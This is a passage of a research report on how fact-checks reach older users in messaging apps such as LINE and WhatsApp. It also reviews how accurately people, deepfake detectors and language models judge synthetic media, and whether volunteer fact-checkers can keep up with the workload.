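But people can also see corrections outside their chats. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021) asked people early in the pandemic which COVID-19 rumours they had seen and whether they had seen an official source confirm or deny them. For the most widespread rumour, which was about drugs, 48.6% of participants had seen a fact-check. The figure was 40.3% for a rumour about the weather and no more than 25% for each of the others. On average, fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen its fact-check.

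That is far better than the near-total absence in the donated groups, but the two results don't contradict each other. The survey relied on people's memories and covered every source, including television and news sites, at a time when governments and newsrooms were focused on the subject. A fake doctor promoting a diabetes cure on a small YouTube channel won't get that much attention, so the chat may be the only place a correction could reach the people who saw it.

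### What the user counts add

Services publish their user numbers more often than how much of the circulating content they cover. LINE has about 22 million users in Taiwan, according to LY Corporation, and the shares below are based on that figure.

| Service | Count | Date | Number | Share of LINE users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cofacts bot** | Users in one month | Mid-2022 | 57,000 | 0.3% |
| **Cofacts website** | Visitors in one month | Mid-2022 | 500,000 | 2.3% |
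| **LINE Fact Checker** | Friends of the account | October 2024 | 860,000 | 3.9% |
| **LINE Fact Checker** | People who had ever submitted something | October 2024 | 810,000 | 3.7% |
| **Auntie Meiyu** | Friends of the account | Around 2020 | 300,000 | 1.4% |
| **Auntie Meiyu** | Subscribers | Later | 500,000 | 2.3% |

The Cofacts figures come from Stempeck, who published them in May 2023 but did the interviews in mid-2022. Carol Hsu gave Taiwan FactCheck Center the lower figure for Auntie Meiyu, and the higher one is Bui's. MyGoPen doesn't seem to have published a count.

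India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit is the clearest comparison for WhatsApp. By February 2025, more than 10,000 people had used its chatbot, about 0.002% of the country's more than 500 million WhatsApp users. The unit had been open for less than a year and handles only suspected synthetic audio and video, so this share would be small even if the unit were well known.

None of these percentages is the share of people who saw a rumour and then saw the answer. The counts also measure different things. Cofacts' 57,000 people used its bot within one month, while LINE Fact Checker's 810,000 submitters accumulated over more than five years. At its busiest, during the pandemic, the LINE account had just over 10,000 users a day, or about 0.05% of LINE's users. Its friend count would include anyone who added it in 2020 and never opened it again, unless they removed it.

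Adding the percentages would not give a total for Taiwan either, because one person can use several services. A service's own count also leaves out people who read its answers elsewhere. For example, LINE Fact Checker passes on answers from Cofacts and MyGoPen, and Cofacts' bot figures don't include the people who get them there.

One user can also bring an answer to many other people, particularly through a group bot. Taiwan FactCheck Center noted in a fact-check updated in 2022 that people could add Auntie Meiyu, Trend Micro's bot and Cofacts to group chats, but not MyGoPen. Once a member invites Auntie Meiyu, the whole group can see its replies, but with MyGoPen each person has to ask for themselves or rely on somebody to forward the answer.

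Forwarding can multiply a service's audience several times and still leave out nearly everyone. As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of Cofacts' 57,000 monthly bot users each posted one answer in a group of ten, with no overlap between the groups. About 128,000 other people could see an answer, bringing the total to about 185,000, or 0.8% of LINE's users in Taiwan. If all the bot users did this, the figure would be 2.6%. An answer to a particular rumour, however, only needs to reach the groups where that rumour went.

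For individual messages, Cofacts shows how many times in the past 31 days people have viewed the page and asked about the message on LINE. These counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many LINE users received the message. A hundred queries would be an excellent result for a rumour that reached 200 people but a poor one for a rumour that reached two million.

The Cofacts website had almost nine times as many visitors as the bot had users, so many people may find answers by searching the web instead of forwarding messages to the bot. During elections and disease outbreaks, LINE also publishes fact-checks outside chats, in a special section of its news service, LINE TODAY. LINE TODAY has 18 million users, so the section could reach many more people than any of the bots, including people who wouldn't think to ask a bot. The interview doesn't include the number of users who read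 the fact-checks.

### No figures for older users

Many of the services started with older relatives in mind, but none of the published counts separates older users from younger ones. It is therefore unclear whether most questions come from older people or from their adult children asking about something a parent sent. Staff who answer questions one-to-one may have a good idea of who is asking. MyGoPen offered this kind of help on LINE as well as an automated bot, according to its founder, Yeh (2020).

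Operators and researchers often lack information about the people who use these services. Hsu said that LINE gave her no personal data about the people using her bot. The data from the Indian tiplines in 2019 and 2021, and from the Taiwanese bot in 2020, identified senders only by anonymous codes, which show whether the same person sent two messages but not how old that person was. A service could ask users an optional question about their age range. That would at least show which age groups send messages in, though not which ones see the answers.

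To learn what reaches older people's groups, researchers would need older people to donate messages. A large Indian project, described in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025), shows that this is practical. Its survey team visited randomly chosen villages in Uttar Pradesh and recruited volunteers to fill census-based quotas for age, caste and religion. About 3,500 people donated messages from 5,953 groups, covering two months before the donation and two months after it. The project studied how harmful messages spread, not whether fact-checks followed them, and its results aren't split by age.

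Its groups were mostly large, with a median of 104 members, so a study of family chats would have to recruit differently. It would also need to look beyond viral messages, which made up only about 1.5% of all messages in Liu and colleagues' data. A false cancer tip that one aunt sends to three groups would never get the "Forwarded many times" label, but it could still matter a great deal to a member of one of those groups.

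A study could settle the question by recruiting people over 60, and younger people for comparison, and asking them to share their ordinary family groups, including small ones. Fact-checkers would identify the false items and note which were synthetic. The researchers could then check the services' databases to see whether anyone had submitted each item, and search the following weeks of the chat for an answer. They would also need to ask participants whether they had seen a correction elsewhere or received one privately, since neither would show up in the group.

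The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If researchers followed 300 false items and found no fact-check after any of them, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of fact-checks was below 1%, provided the items were independent. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items. In practice, several items would come from the same groups, so researchers would need more than 300.

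Privacy would be harder to handle, because one member can agree to donate a group's messages without the others' consent. The tool that Garimella and colleagues used removes names, phone numbers and email addresses and blurs faces in images. Blurring protects a grandchild in a family photograph, but it would also hide an AI-generated doctor's face, which researchers would need to examine along with the rest of the image. They could take a fingerprint of each file before blurring it and compare it with those of files people have sent to checking services. If nobody had sent in a particular synthetic video, they would need permission to look at the original.

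## Are the answers right when the content is synthetic?

Cofacts volunteers agreed with professionals on 98.8% of the messages that Zhao and Naaman compared, but those were text rumours, which a volunteer can settle by looking up the claim. Looking up a doctor's claims doesn't show whether the doctor is AI-generated. Zhao and Naaman didn't test how well volunteers can tell whether content is AI-generated, and neither Mei-chun Lee's fieldwork nor Chen's case study measures this. There may be no published figure for any volunteer service's accuracy on synthetic media.

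Cofacts volunteers also had no built-in tools for image forensics, metadata analysis or AI detection when Chen described the platform in early 2026, though the community was discussing and developing an AI tool. A volunteer who suspects a video has to judge it by eye, try an outside detector or search for the original. Researchers have tested the first two methods, but mostly on younger people and on files that had not been sent through a family chat.

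### Judging by eye and ear

In recent experiments with AI video, people did only a little better than guessing. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (*Synthetic Realities*, 2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real and half made by three generators, including Google's Veo 3. Participants were right 60% of the time, and they often mistook natural scenes for AI.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used footage of wars, disasters and public emergencies, the kind that alarms a group chat. They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips and used nine generators to continue the video from it. Twenty reviewers watched real and generated clips in random order and labelled each one "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They identified 76% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, as generated, but only 41%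 of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one.

Knowing about AI doesn't seem to help much. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on 22 clips with simulated social-media compression. The specialists caught 33% of the fakes and the students 46%, but with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance. People did better in *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 participants were right about 75% of the time, more often than any detector in the study. Many of its fakes had obvious changes of visual style, which people caught more easily than subtle edits.

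Forwarding makes pictures harder to judge. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 20,000 images between two and six times through WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and five other services, though not LINE. They then asked 192 people to judge a selection. With everyday subjects, participants caught 65% of the original AI images and 47% of the forwarded ones. With subjects such as war, disasters and public health, they caught 46% and 23%. After seeing a few more examples, they caught 66% of the forwarded everyday images and 42% of those on the other subjects. This is encouraging for people who train volunteers, but the second test came straight after the examples, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

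People also have difficulty recognizing synthetic voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners matched a cloned voice to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* compares an online listening game in 2026 with a similar one in 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The paper attributes this to growing suspicion, though part of the fall could be because the later game drew on collections of real speech that didn't exist in 2021.

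| Study | Material | AI items people caught | Real items people called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liang and colleagues** | Crisis videos | 60% | 23% |
| **Liu and colleagues** | Compressed videos | 45% | 33% |
| **Li and colleagues** | Everyday pictures sent through apps | 47% | 28% |
| **Li and colleagues** | War, disaster and similar pictures sent through apps | 23% | 21% |
| ***Eroding Trust in Real Speech*** | Speech | 71% | 36% |
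| **Kim and colleagues** | Clean portraits | 85% | 14% |

Of these studies, only the portrait experiment reports results for people in their sixties. They did worst, and no participant was over 69. Hearing may also matter. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants correctly judged 76.4% of clips with sound, compared with 88.0% for hearing participants, mainly because they rejected more genuine clips. Hearing loss is common in old age, so older relatives might make the same mistake, but the study did not compare age groups.

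### What compression does to detectors

Many detectors look for faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Messaging apps shrink files by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, which can also remove those patterns.

Liu and colleagues tested how repeated compression affects 18 detectors, using 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited. They worked out the compression settings that WhatsApp, WeChat, TikTok and three other platforms apply to real uploads, then compressed the clips with those settings between one and 20 times. One of their measures is how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip, which guessing would achieve half the time. On this measure, a detector called WaveRep fell from 93% before compression to close to 50% after five rounds. Another detector, D3, which uses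 changes between frames, stayed near 69% however often they compressed the clips.

WhatsApp's forward button normally passes on the copy that the app has already compressed, so forwarding a clip five times does not necessarily compress it five times. Saving a clip and uploading it again, or moving it from one app to another, does more damage. A clip that reached the family directly from its maker may therefore still contain some of the patterns.

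A service could reduce false alarms by setting its detector to flag only the most suspicious clips. But when Liu and colleagues set every detector to flag 1% of real clips, the best caught 14% of the fakes, and one detector, D3, caught about 1%. Phone footage is a particular problem because D3, at its normal setting, wrongly flagged real videos 39 percentage points more often when they had common camera faults, such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grain in dim light.

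Liang and colleagues tried a harsher treatment. They re-encoded the clips, halved the width and height, cut the frame rate to eight per second and added a made-up news logo. Across five set-ups of AI models trained to detect synthetic video, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Few messaging apps would reduce the frame rate that far, so this is closer to a worst case than to a typical forwarded video. The logo is the most worrying part, because scammers can add one in seconds. Adding it to clips that had otherwise only been re-encoded cut the share caught from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though the scene itself was unchanged.

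Some detectors still catch AI images after they have been sent through a messaging app. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the best detector caught 94% of AI images before sending and 93% afterwards, while another fell from 98% to under 1%. The best detector caught only 64% of AI images that someone had printed and scanned or photographed from a page or screen. The researchers had trained most of the detectors on part of the same image collection they used for the test, so the detectors would probably do worse on unfamiliar files.

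Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, avoided this by keeping their test clips secret from the 12 competing teams. On the measure Liu and colleagues used, the leading teams averaged 88% on untouched clips and 77% on clips compressed with H.264, a common video format. When the organisers played the clips on a screen and filmed them with another camera, the average fell to 62%. An older relative who doesn't know how to save a video might share it by filming the screen.

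General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have become good at telling whether clean images are AI-generated. Kim and colleagues tested 19 of them on the portraits from their experiment with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%, above the average for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Across the models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test, mostly with different example pictures.

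The same GPT model did much worse on images from real controversies. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.4%, with the two groups weighted equally. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. On average, ten dedicated image detectors caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Newer general models may do better, but the gap between clean portraits and circulating images is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure from clean files.

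Audio detectors also lose accuracy on compressed files. WhatsApp stores voice notes in a format called Opus at a low data rate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes results for Opus and two similar formats. The figures appear to be error rates at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. On real-world recordings, a standard detector's error rate rose from about 8% to 11% at 24 kilobits per second and to 25% at 12. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) also found large accuracy losses for most detectors on speech compressed to 8 kilobits per second, even though the speech still sounded good to people.

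The video tests by Liu and colleagues and by Trapeznikov and colleagues did not include sound. A detector that checks only the picture could correctly label the footage real and still leave viewers deceived by a cloned voice added to it. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit often received videos of this kind.

### How many flagged clips are really AI?

Even when a detector's error rates are known, its flags can be right most of the time or hardly ever, depending on how much of the incoming content is synthetic. On altered clips, the best team's detector in the contest run by Trapeznikov and colleagues caught 66% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 18% of the real videos. Suppose a tipline used this detector on 1,000 forwarded clips.

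| | If 2% are synthetic | If 30% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic clips** | 20 | 300 |
| **Synthetic clips flagged (66%)** | 13 | 198 |
| **Real clips** | 980 | 700 |
| **Real clips flagged (18%)** | 176 | 126 |
| **All flagged clips** | 189 | 324 |
| **Share of flagged clips that are AI** | 7% | 61% |

The general formula, where *p* is the share of clips that are synthetic, *h* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real clips that it wrongly flags, is:

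share of flagged clips that are AI = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 2% of clips were synthetic and a bot replied "this is AI" to every clip it flagged, about 13 in 14 of those replies would be wrong. If 30% were synthetic, about four in ten would be wrong, and 102 of the 676 unflagged clips would be AI. A group bot that scans everything, including birthday videos, is probably closer to the first case. A tipline for suspected deepfakes is probably closer to the second, because people have already picked out the clips they doubt. A detector that is useful to a tipline's staff may therefore be useless for automatic replies in a family chat.

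A lower false-alarm rate makes flags much more reliable. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same error rates on 1,000 forwarded pictures as in the image test, 44% of the pictures it flagged would be AI-generated if 2% of the 1,000 were, and 94% if 30% were.

Another remedy is to require several detectors to agree, as the Deepfakes Analysis Unit does before it consults outside experts. If three detectors each had the contest winner's error rates and made their mistakes independently, all three would flag about six of the 20 fakes and six of the 980 real clips. Half of the flagged clips would be AI, but 14 fakes would get through. In practice, detectors tend to share weaknesses. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the AI images got past at least three-quarters of their detectors, and adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't catch many of those.

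### Provenance marks

A provenance mark avoids some of this guesswork because the software that makes a file also records that it did so. The two best-known kinds work differently.

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. A camera or AI generator that uses the standard records which tool made the image, calculates a code from the file's contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the right software can check the signature and recalculate the code. If somebody has changed the image without updating the record, the codes won't match.

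WhatsApp and LINE compress photos and videos sent in the ordinary way, and a C2PA record is unlikely to survive this. WhatsApp users can keep the file unchanged by sending it as a document, but hardly anyone would do that for a funny clip. A missing record isn't evidence that an image is AI-generated, since most real photographs never had one.

SynthID, Google's watermark, is part of the picture or sound itself. The generator makes changes throughout the file that are too small to notice, and Google's software looks for the pattern they form. Google designed it to survive compression and cropping, so it has a much better chance than a C2PA record of getting through a messaging app. However, public tests on files sent through WhatsApp or LINE are hard to find, so it is uncertain how likely a checker would be to detect it after several uploads. Failing to find SynthID shows only that the file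 has no detectable Google watermark. Another company's generator, or an open one running on someone's own computer, could still have made it.

Fact-checkers already use invisible watermarks. Yu and colleagues describe a plausible-looking picture of an arrival at a hospital. Fact-checkers reported finding a watermark in it, and the post itself disclosed that someone had used AI to enhance the picture. A watermark can prove that AI was involved, but not whether the software invented the event or sharpened a blurry photograph of a real one.

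### Finding the source or checking the claim

Two Cofacts entries show how volunteers can answer without analysing the pixels. They are only illustrations, because nobody has checked a representative sample of such replies and both entries appear under the same username, Lin.

In the first, someone submitted a video with the words "Teddy Gen AI" in it. Lin replied on Cofacts that the video is AI-generated, pointed to the creator's mark in the clip and linked to a Facebook account of the same name. This is stronger evidence than a detector's score, because the creator discloses the use of AI in the name and any reader can open the link. Compression wouldn't have mattered as long as the name stayed legible, but Lin would have had much less to go on if someone had cropped it out. Lin labelled the message "contains misinformation", although the creator had marked the clip as AI. Readers have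 to open the reply to learn about the mark.

The other entry is the health presenter's warning about AI-generated doctors. Two of the presenter's signs of a fake concern the channel that posted the video. The channel has uploaded a great many videos within about a year, and it hides a disclaimer about accuracy in its description. Both signs can still work when the video is flawless, but a relative who receives a downloaded clip can't see the channel.

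Lin's advice not to rely on blurred lips reflects a change in how people make these videos. The older method, the lip-sync deepfake, replaces the mouth in a real video and can leave a smudge where the new part joins the old, but a fully generated presenter has no such join. In 2024 Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, still listed blurred lips among the signs to watch for. A family that remembers this tip could take clear lips as proof that the doctor is real. Lin's Cofacts reply says that no real doctor is behind the advice, without offering a new visual sign. It links to a news article and a fact-check by Taiwan FactCheck Center, so the volunteer was partly passing on specialists' work.

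Background knowledge can also show that a realistic-looking image is fake. In the test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted an image of the Hollywood sign on fire because the light and terrain looked realistic. Another model, Kimi K3, rejected it, partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question, which a volunteer could have checked in a minute. In another example, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. Almost everything in the photograph was real, so finding the change required comparing it with the original.

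People who forward a doubtful post can help by sending a screenshot of the whole post, including the caption and any logos. Yu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 126 AI images that had circulated inside posts or collages. It identified 78% of the fakes when given the whole file and 60% when given only the cropped picture. The material around the picture could include a watermark or a warning from someone who had already exposed the fake. It can also mislead, as the news logo did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

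None of this helps much with a private voice note. Suppose a grandmother receives a message in her grandson's voice saying that he has had an accident and needs money. Volunteers would find no public original to compare it with, and no newspaper or hospital website where they could check whether the accident happened. They would have to judge a short, compressed recording of someone they have never heard. The grandmother knows his voice, but a good clone would probably fool her.

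She can check by calling him on the number she already has. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a US retirement community. Many said they already contacted trusted relatives directly when something seemed suspicious. But they have to become suspicious first, and some didn't believe a cloned voice could fool them. A tipline could still help by telling people to make the call before it attempts any analysis.

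A leaked recording of a politician is harder to verify, because the politician may have a reason to lie about whether it is real. Forensics experts can examine the recording, as they did in the Bolivian cases, but they may not reach a conclusion if it is short or noisy.

### When checkers cannot tell

Fact-checkers need to be able to answer that they don't know. Liang and colleagues report that reviewers in the crisis-video experiment chose "uncertain" for only about 6% of the generated clips and 5% of the real ones, while wrongly calling 34% of the generated clips real and 23% of the real ones generated. If volunteers are similarly overconfident, Cofacts would need both a "cannot tell" label and an explanation of when to use it, for example when a volunteer has found no original and has only an odd-looking hand to go on.

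A useful "cannot tell" answer separates what the checker has established from what is still unknown. For a video of an AI-generated doctor, the checker might say that nobody can confirm how it was made, but that the hospital has never employed him and doesn't offer the treatment. For a silent clip of an explosion, the checker may only be able to add that no reliable outlet has reported the explosion yet, and a worried relative could easily take that to mean the clip is fake.

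Calling real footage fake can do as much harm as missing a fake. When a detector wrongly flagged the video from the Georgian court case as fake, experts caught the error, but an automatic bot would have sent the false result to every group that shared the clip.

People can also exploit the doubt to dismiss embarrassing recordings of themselves. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said two leaked recordings of him were fabricated. Independent experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged the second recording authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the first, which was short and noisy. A checking service would have needed to give a different answer for each recording, and "probably AI" would have been wrong for at least the second.

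People often seem to suspect that an image is AI-generated when they can't tell. Li and colleagues asked participants which way they leaned when they couldn't decide about an image. Of those who had judged everyday pictures, 70% said AI, as did 89% of those who had judged pictures of wars, disasters and similar subjects. Their actual answers were less suspicious, and they judged most of the forwarded AI images to be real. But someone who leans towards AI when unsure about a genuine video of floodwater entering the next village may not leave in time.

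## Can checking keep up when fakes are cheap and easy to vary?

During India's 2024 general election, more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms collaborated on fact-checks through a project called Shakti. According to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), 86% of what they checked was images or video, but only 2% was AI-generated. The Forum attributed the low figure to the cost of making sophisticated deepfakes and to generators that handled few of India's languages, and it expected more deepfakes as costs fell. By their own counts, several fact-checkers now find that AI-generated content makes up roughly a seventh to a quarter of their work.

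### The synthetic share since 2024

BOOM's figures, from Chowdhury, show the change in India. For Brazil, Agência Brasil (2026) reported a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects monthly counts from a network of fact-checkers. The table takes the October count from EDMO (2025), the December count from EDMO (2026) and the count for the following June from EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). The British figure comes from Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

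| Fact-checker | Period | Checks of AI content | Share of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BOOM** | 2024 | 108 | 8.4% |
| **BOOM** | 2025 | 219 | 20.5% |
| **Lupa** | 2024 | 39 | 4.6% |
| **Lupa** | 2025 | 159 | 25% |
| **EDMO network** | October 2025 | 210 | 12% |
| **EDMO network** | December 2025 | 252 | 16% |
| **EDMO network** | June 2026 | 210 | 15% |
| **Full Fact** | October 2026 | Not given | Nearly 25% |

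The rise has been uneven. The European share fell to about 11% in May 2026, then rose again in June, probably because of a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup. The network checked the same number of AI items that June as in the previous October, and June's share was higher only because members published fewer articles overall.

Something similar happened in India and Brazil. Based on the percentages, BOOM published about 1,290 fact-checks in 2024 and 1,067 in 2025, and its checks of non-AI content fell from about 1,185 to 848. Lupa's non-AI checks fell from roughly 810 to 480. Neither organisation seems to have added AI checks on top of its old workload. The AI checks may have displaced others, but there may also have been less to check after India's general election, or fewer staff to do it.

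These proportions describe what fact-checkers chose to examine, mostly from public social media, not what circulates in family chats. A newsroom may pick an AI video because it is spectacular and easy to explain. None of the counts shows whether an older person received the item.

Much of the new work is also low-stakes. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 AI checks as "slop", low-quality filler made to attract clicks, such as celebrities shown at a Hindu festival they never attended. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026 and judged that 66 (58.9%) had little or no potential to cause specific harms such as financial loss, damage to health or social unrest. The sample isn't representative, but it suggests that a service could leave many synthetic items until last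 without much danger.

A newsroom can skip easy questions more readily than a tipline can. Someone who forwards a video of an elephant rescuing a dog is waiting for a reply, and if the tipline never answers easy questions, that person may not send in a later claim about a diabetes cure.

### Twelve volunteers and 250 messages a week

Cofacts' published figures, as given by Chen, show about 250 new messages a week from around 210 people and 12 active volunteers to answer them, or about 21 messages per volunteer. If each reply took 20 minutes, as Mei-chun Lee's did, answering them all would take 83 hours a week, or about seven hours per volunteer. In practice, a few people have done most of the work.

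Taiwan FactCheck Center produced just over 540 fact-checks in the year, or about ten a week, according to Chen and Ho's *2025 in Review*. Its articles take more research than Cofacts' 140-character replies, so the two aren't interchangeable, but the Center clearly couldn't take over Cofacts' queue.

Cofacts adds repeat requests to existing entries, so the 250 probably already exclude some repeats. New entries can still include reworded rumours and altered videos that better software could link to an earlier answer.

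Suppose the volunteers can write 250 replies a week and are just keeping up. If *S* is the number of new messages, *m* the share that better matching could settle and *C* the number of replies that volunteers can write, then:

weekly growth in the backlog = *S*(1 − *m*) − *C*

With *S* doubled to 500 and no more volunteers, the results are:

| Share settled by matching | Messages left | Messages per volunteer | Weekly change in backlog | Backlog after a year |
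|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 500 | 42 | +250 | 13,000 |
| **25%** | 375 | 31 | +125 | 6,500 |
| **50%** | 250 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| **75%** | 125 | 10 | −125 | 0, with time to spare |

If the volunteers answered messages in order and matching settled none of them, a message that arrived after ten weeks would wait another ten weeks for a reply. If matching settled a quarter of them, the wait would be five weeks. Either reply would come too late to be useful for a video that peaks on its first day. Cofacts' volunteers choose what to answer, so some people would still get a quick reply and others would never get one.

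To keep the backlog from growing, matching must settle at least 1 − *C*/*S* of the messages, which is 50% at 500 messages a week, 75% at 1,000 and 90% at 2,500.

Synthetic media could cause a backlog even if the number of messages stayed the same. If a quarter of the 250 messages were synthetic and each took three times as long to check as a text rumour, the total work would rise by half (0.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5). The volunteers would then check about 167 messages a week and fall behind by 83. The threefold difference is an invented figure, but checking an AI video could easily take an hour if it needs both a source search and a medical check.

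Another 12 volunteers could handle a doubled workload, and Cofacts has tried to recruit volunteers through meetups and workshops. Specialist fact-checkers also need money for salaries. *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes the profession's annual conference in June 2026 as taking place amid financial challenges and obstacles from governments.

### Copies, variations and new claims

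Matching saves work only if something repeats. If the extra 250 messages are all copies of one video, one fact-check covers them. If they are 250 newly generated videos based on ten scripts, ten fact-checks could be enough, provided the software recognises the scripts. If they make 250 unrelated claims, matching doesn't help.

Copies are the easiest of these, even when altered. In Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge, a public contest held in 2021, teams searched a collection of a million pictures for the sources of altered ones. The alterations included crops, filters, added text and pasting one picture inside another, and most of the pictures teams had to look up had no source in the collection. The winner scored 0.83 for average precision, which reaches 1 only if a system ranks every true match above every false one. In Meta's video contest two years later, the best system for finding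 copied videos scored 0.87.

The contests didn't focus on synthetic media, but the results should carry over to copies of a synthetic clip, because this kind of matching doesn't depend on how the original was made. Small services may do worse if they use simpler tools. For example, a fingerprint based on which squares in a picture are brighter than their neighbours changes completely when someone flips the picture left to right, so the software will miss the copy unless it also looks for mirror images.

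Audio matching works in a similar way. The software records which frequencies are loudest at each moment and the time between those peaks, which is how music apps identify a song in a noisy café. A voice note can keep most of that pattern after compression. If a scammer generates the message again with another cloned voice, the peaks move and the match fails, even though the words are the same.

A newly generated video causes the same problem for picture matching. Chen describes how MyGoPen uses a tool called InVID to split a video into still frames, then searches the web for each frame. This can trace a video of a supposed new air-force crash to an air show. It won't find an original for an AI-generated doctor, because there isn't one, though it may find other copies of the clip.

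Different videos can still repeat the same claim. A service can transcribe a new video and compare the meaning of the words with earlier fact-checks, as tiplines do with text. Of the 250 videos based on ten scripts, 240 are repeats, since only the first video from each script is new. If the software recognises 70% of the repeats, it settles 168 videos and leaves 82 for the volunteers. That is far better than 250, but still about a third of their normal week.

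An earlier fact-check of the same claim may only partly answer a new message. The hospital that "Doctor Chen Chi-ming" named had never employed him and knew of no such diabetes therapy. If the same script reappears with a "Doctor Lin", the finding about Chen's employment is useless, but the finding about the therapy still applies. A reply that opens with the medical claim can therefore answer many more videos than one that opens with the stethoscope or the changing face.

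Generators can also vary the claim. One version may promise a cure in three months, and the next a cure in eight weeks at another hospital with a different herb. Software that accepts only close matches will treat these as new claims, while a looser setting will send some people an answer about the wrong hospital. A general reply, such as one explaining that no such treatment cures diabetes, would cover more variations, but a worried patient may not see that it applies to the video on their phone.

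#### When the transcript is wrong

Claim matching also depends on the transcript, and two entries on Cofacts show how this can go wrong. For one video, the transcript is a single sentence repeated seven times, a notice that AI produced the subtitles and that they are for reference only. Software matching this text would link the video to any other with the same notice and miss whatever the speaker said. For an audio file, Cofacts displays what appear to be the instructions given to the transcription software, including one to output only the transcript.

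Two bad transcripts show a weakness in a system meant to save volunteers time, because someone has to open the file to notice the mistake. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Answers written by AI

When matching fails, a service could have AI write the answer. Cofacts already does this in a limited way. It can display an automated analysis below messages that no volunteer has answered. It describes the analysis as preliminary and meant to give readers ideas until a person checks the message.

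The automated analysis can be of little use for video and audio. One video submitted to Cofacts carries the notice "This video is 100% AI generated" and a statement that it shows no real people. The analysis repeats this and adds a warning that synthetic images and sound can seem realistic, along with advice to think critically. It doesn't include the point that the creator's own notice probably settles how the video was made. For the video with the repeated subtitle notice, the analysis includes speculation that AI may have written the text. For the audio file, it includes advice to pay attention to a date, December 2025.

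All three comments respond to the transcript, not to what someone would see or hear. None of the entries had a volunteer's reply. These are only three examples, and the feature may do better with an ordinary text rumour. But advice to be careful doesn't help someone who was already worried enough to ask. Cofacts' planned AI tool, cofacts.ai, may deal with more than transcripts, since Chen mentions it alongside the missing forensic tools.

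A bot can instead look for evidence and write an answer from it. DUBAWA, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, runs one on WhatsApp. A language model interprets the question, and the bot draws its answer from a restricted set of trusted sources. If a news outlet contradicts an existing fact-check, the bot follows the fact-check. The developers cut its response time from about 15 seconds to five.

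That automated service has had plenty of spare capacity. It had answered just over 1,100 requests from more than 250 people since its full launch in May 2024, and at five seconds each, answering them all would take about an hour and a half. DUBAWA names low engagement as a major problem. It reports no accuracy figure, so the bot's record doesn't show whether its answers are good.

#### How accurate are they?

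General-purpose models check claims much better when somebody has already published the evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each rating, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common rating. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models relying on their own knowledge scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Letting them reason for longer added 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, though unevenly, and curated evidence also improved the results.

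Those low scores probably understate how useful the models would be to a family. PolitiFact's scale has six steps, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and picking a neighbouring step is a much smaller mistake than calling a hoax true. Newer models have also come out since. The benefit of curated evidence matters more for group chats. It suggests that AI is most reliable when it explains an existing fact-check, and in those cases matching could have supplied an answer anyway.

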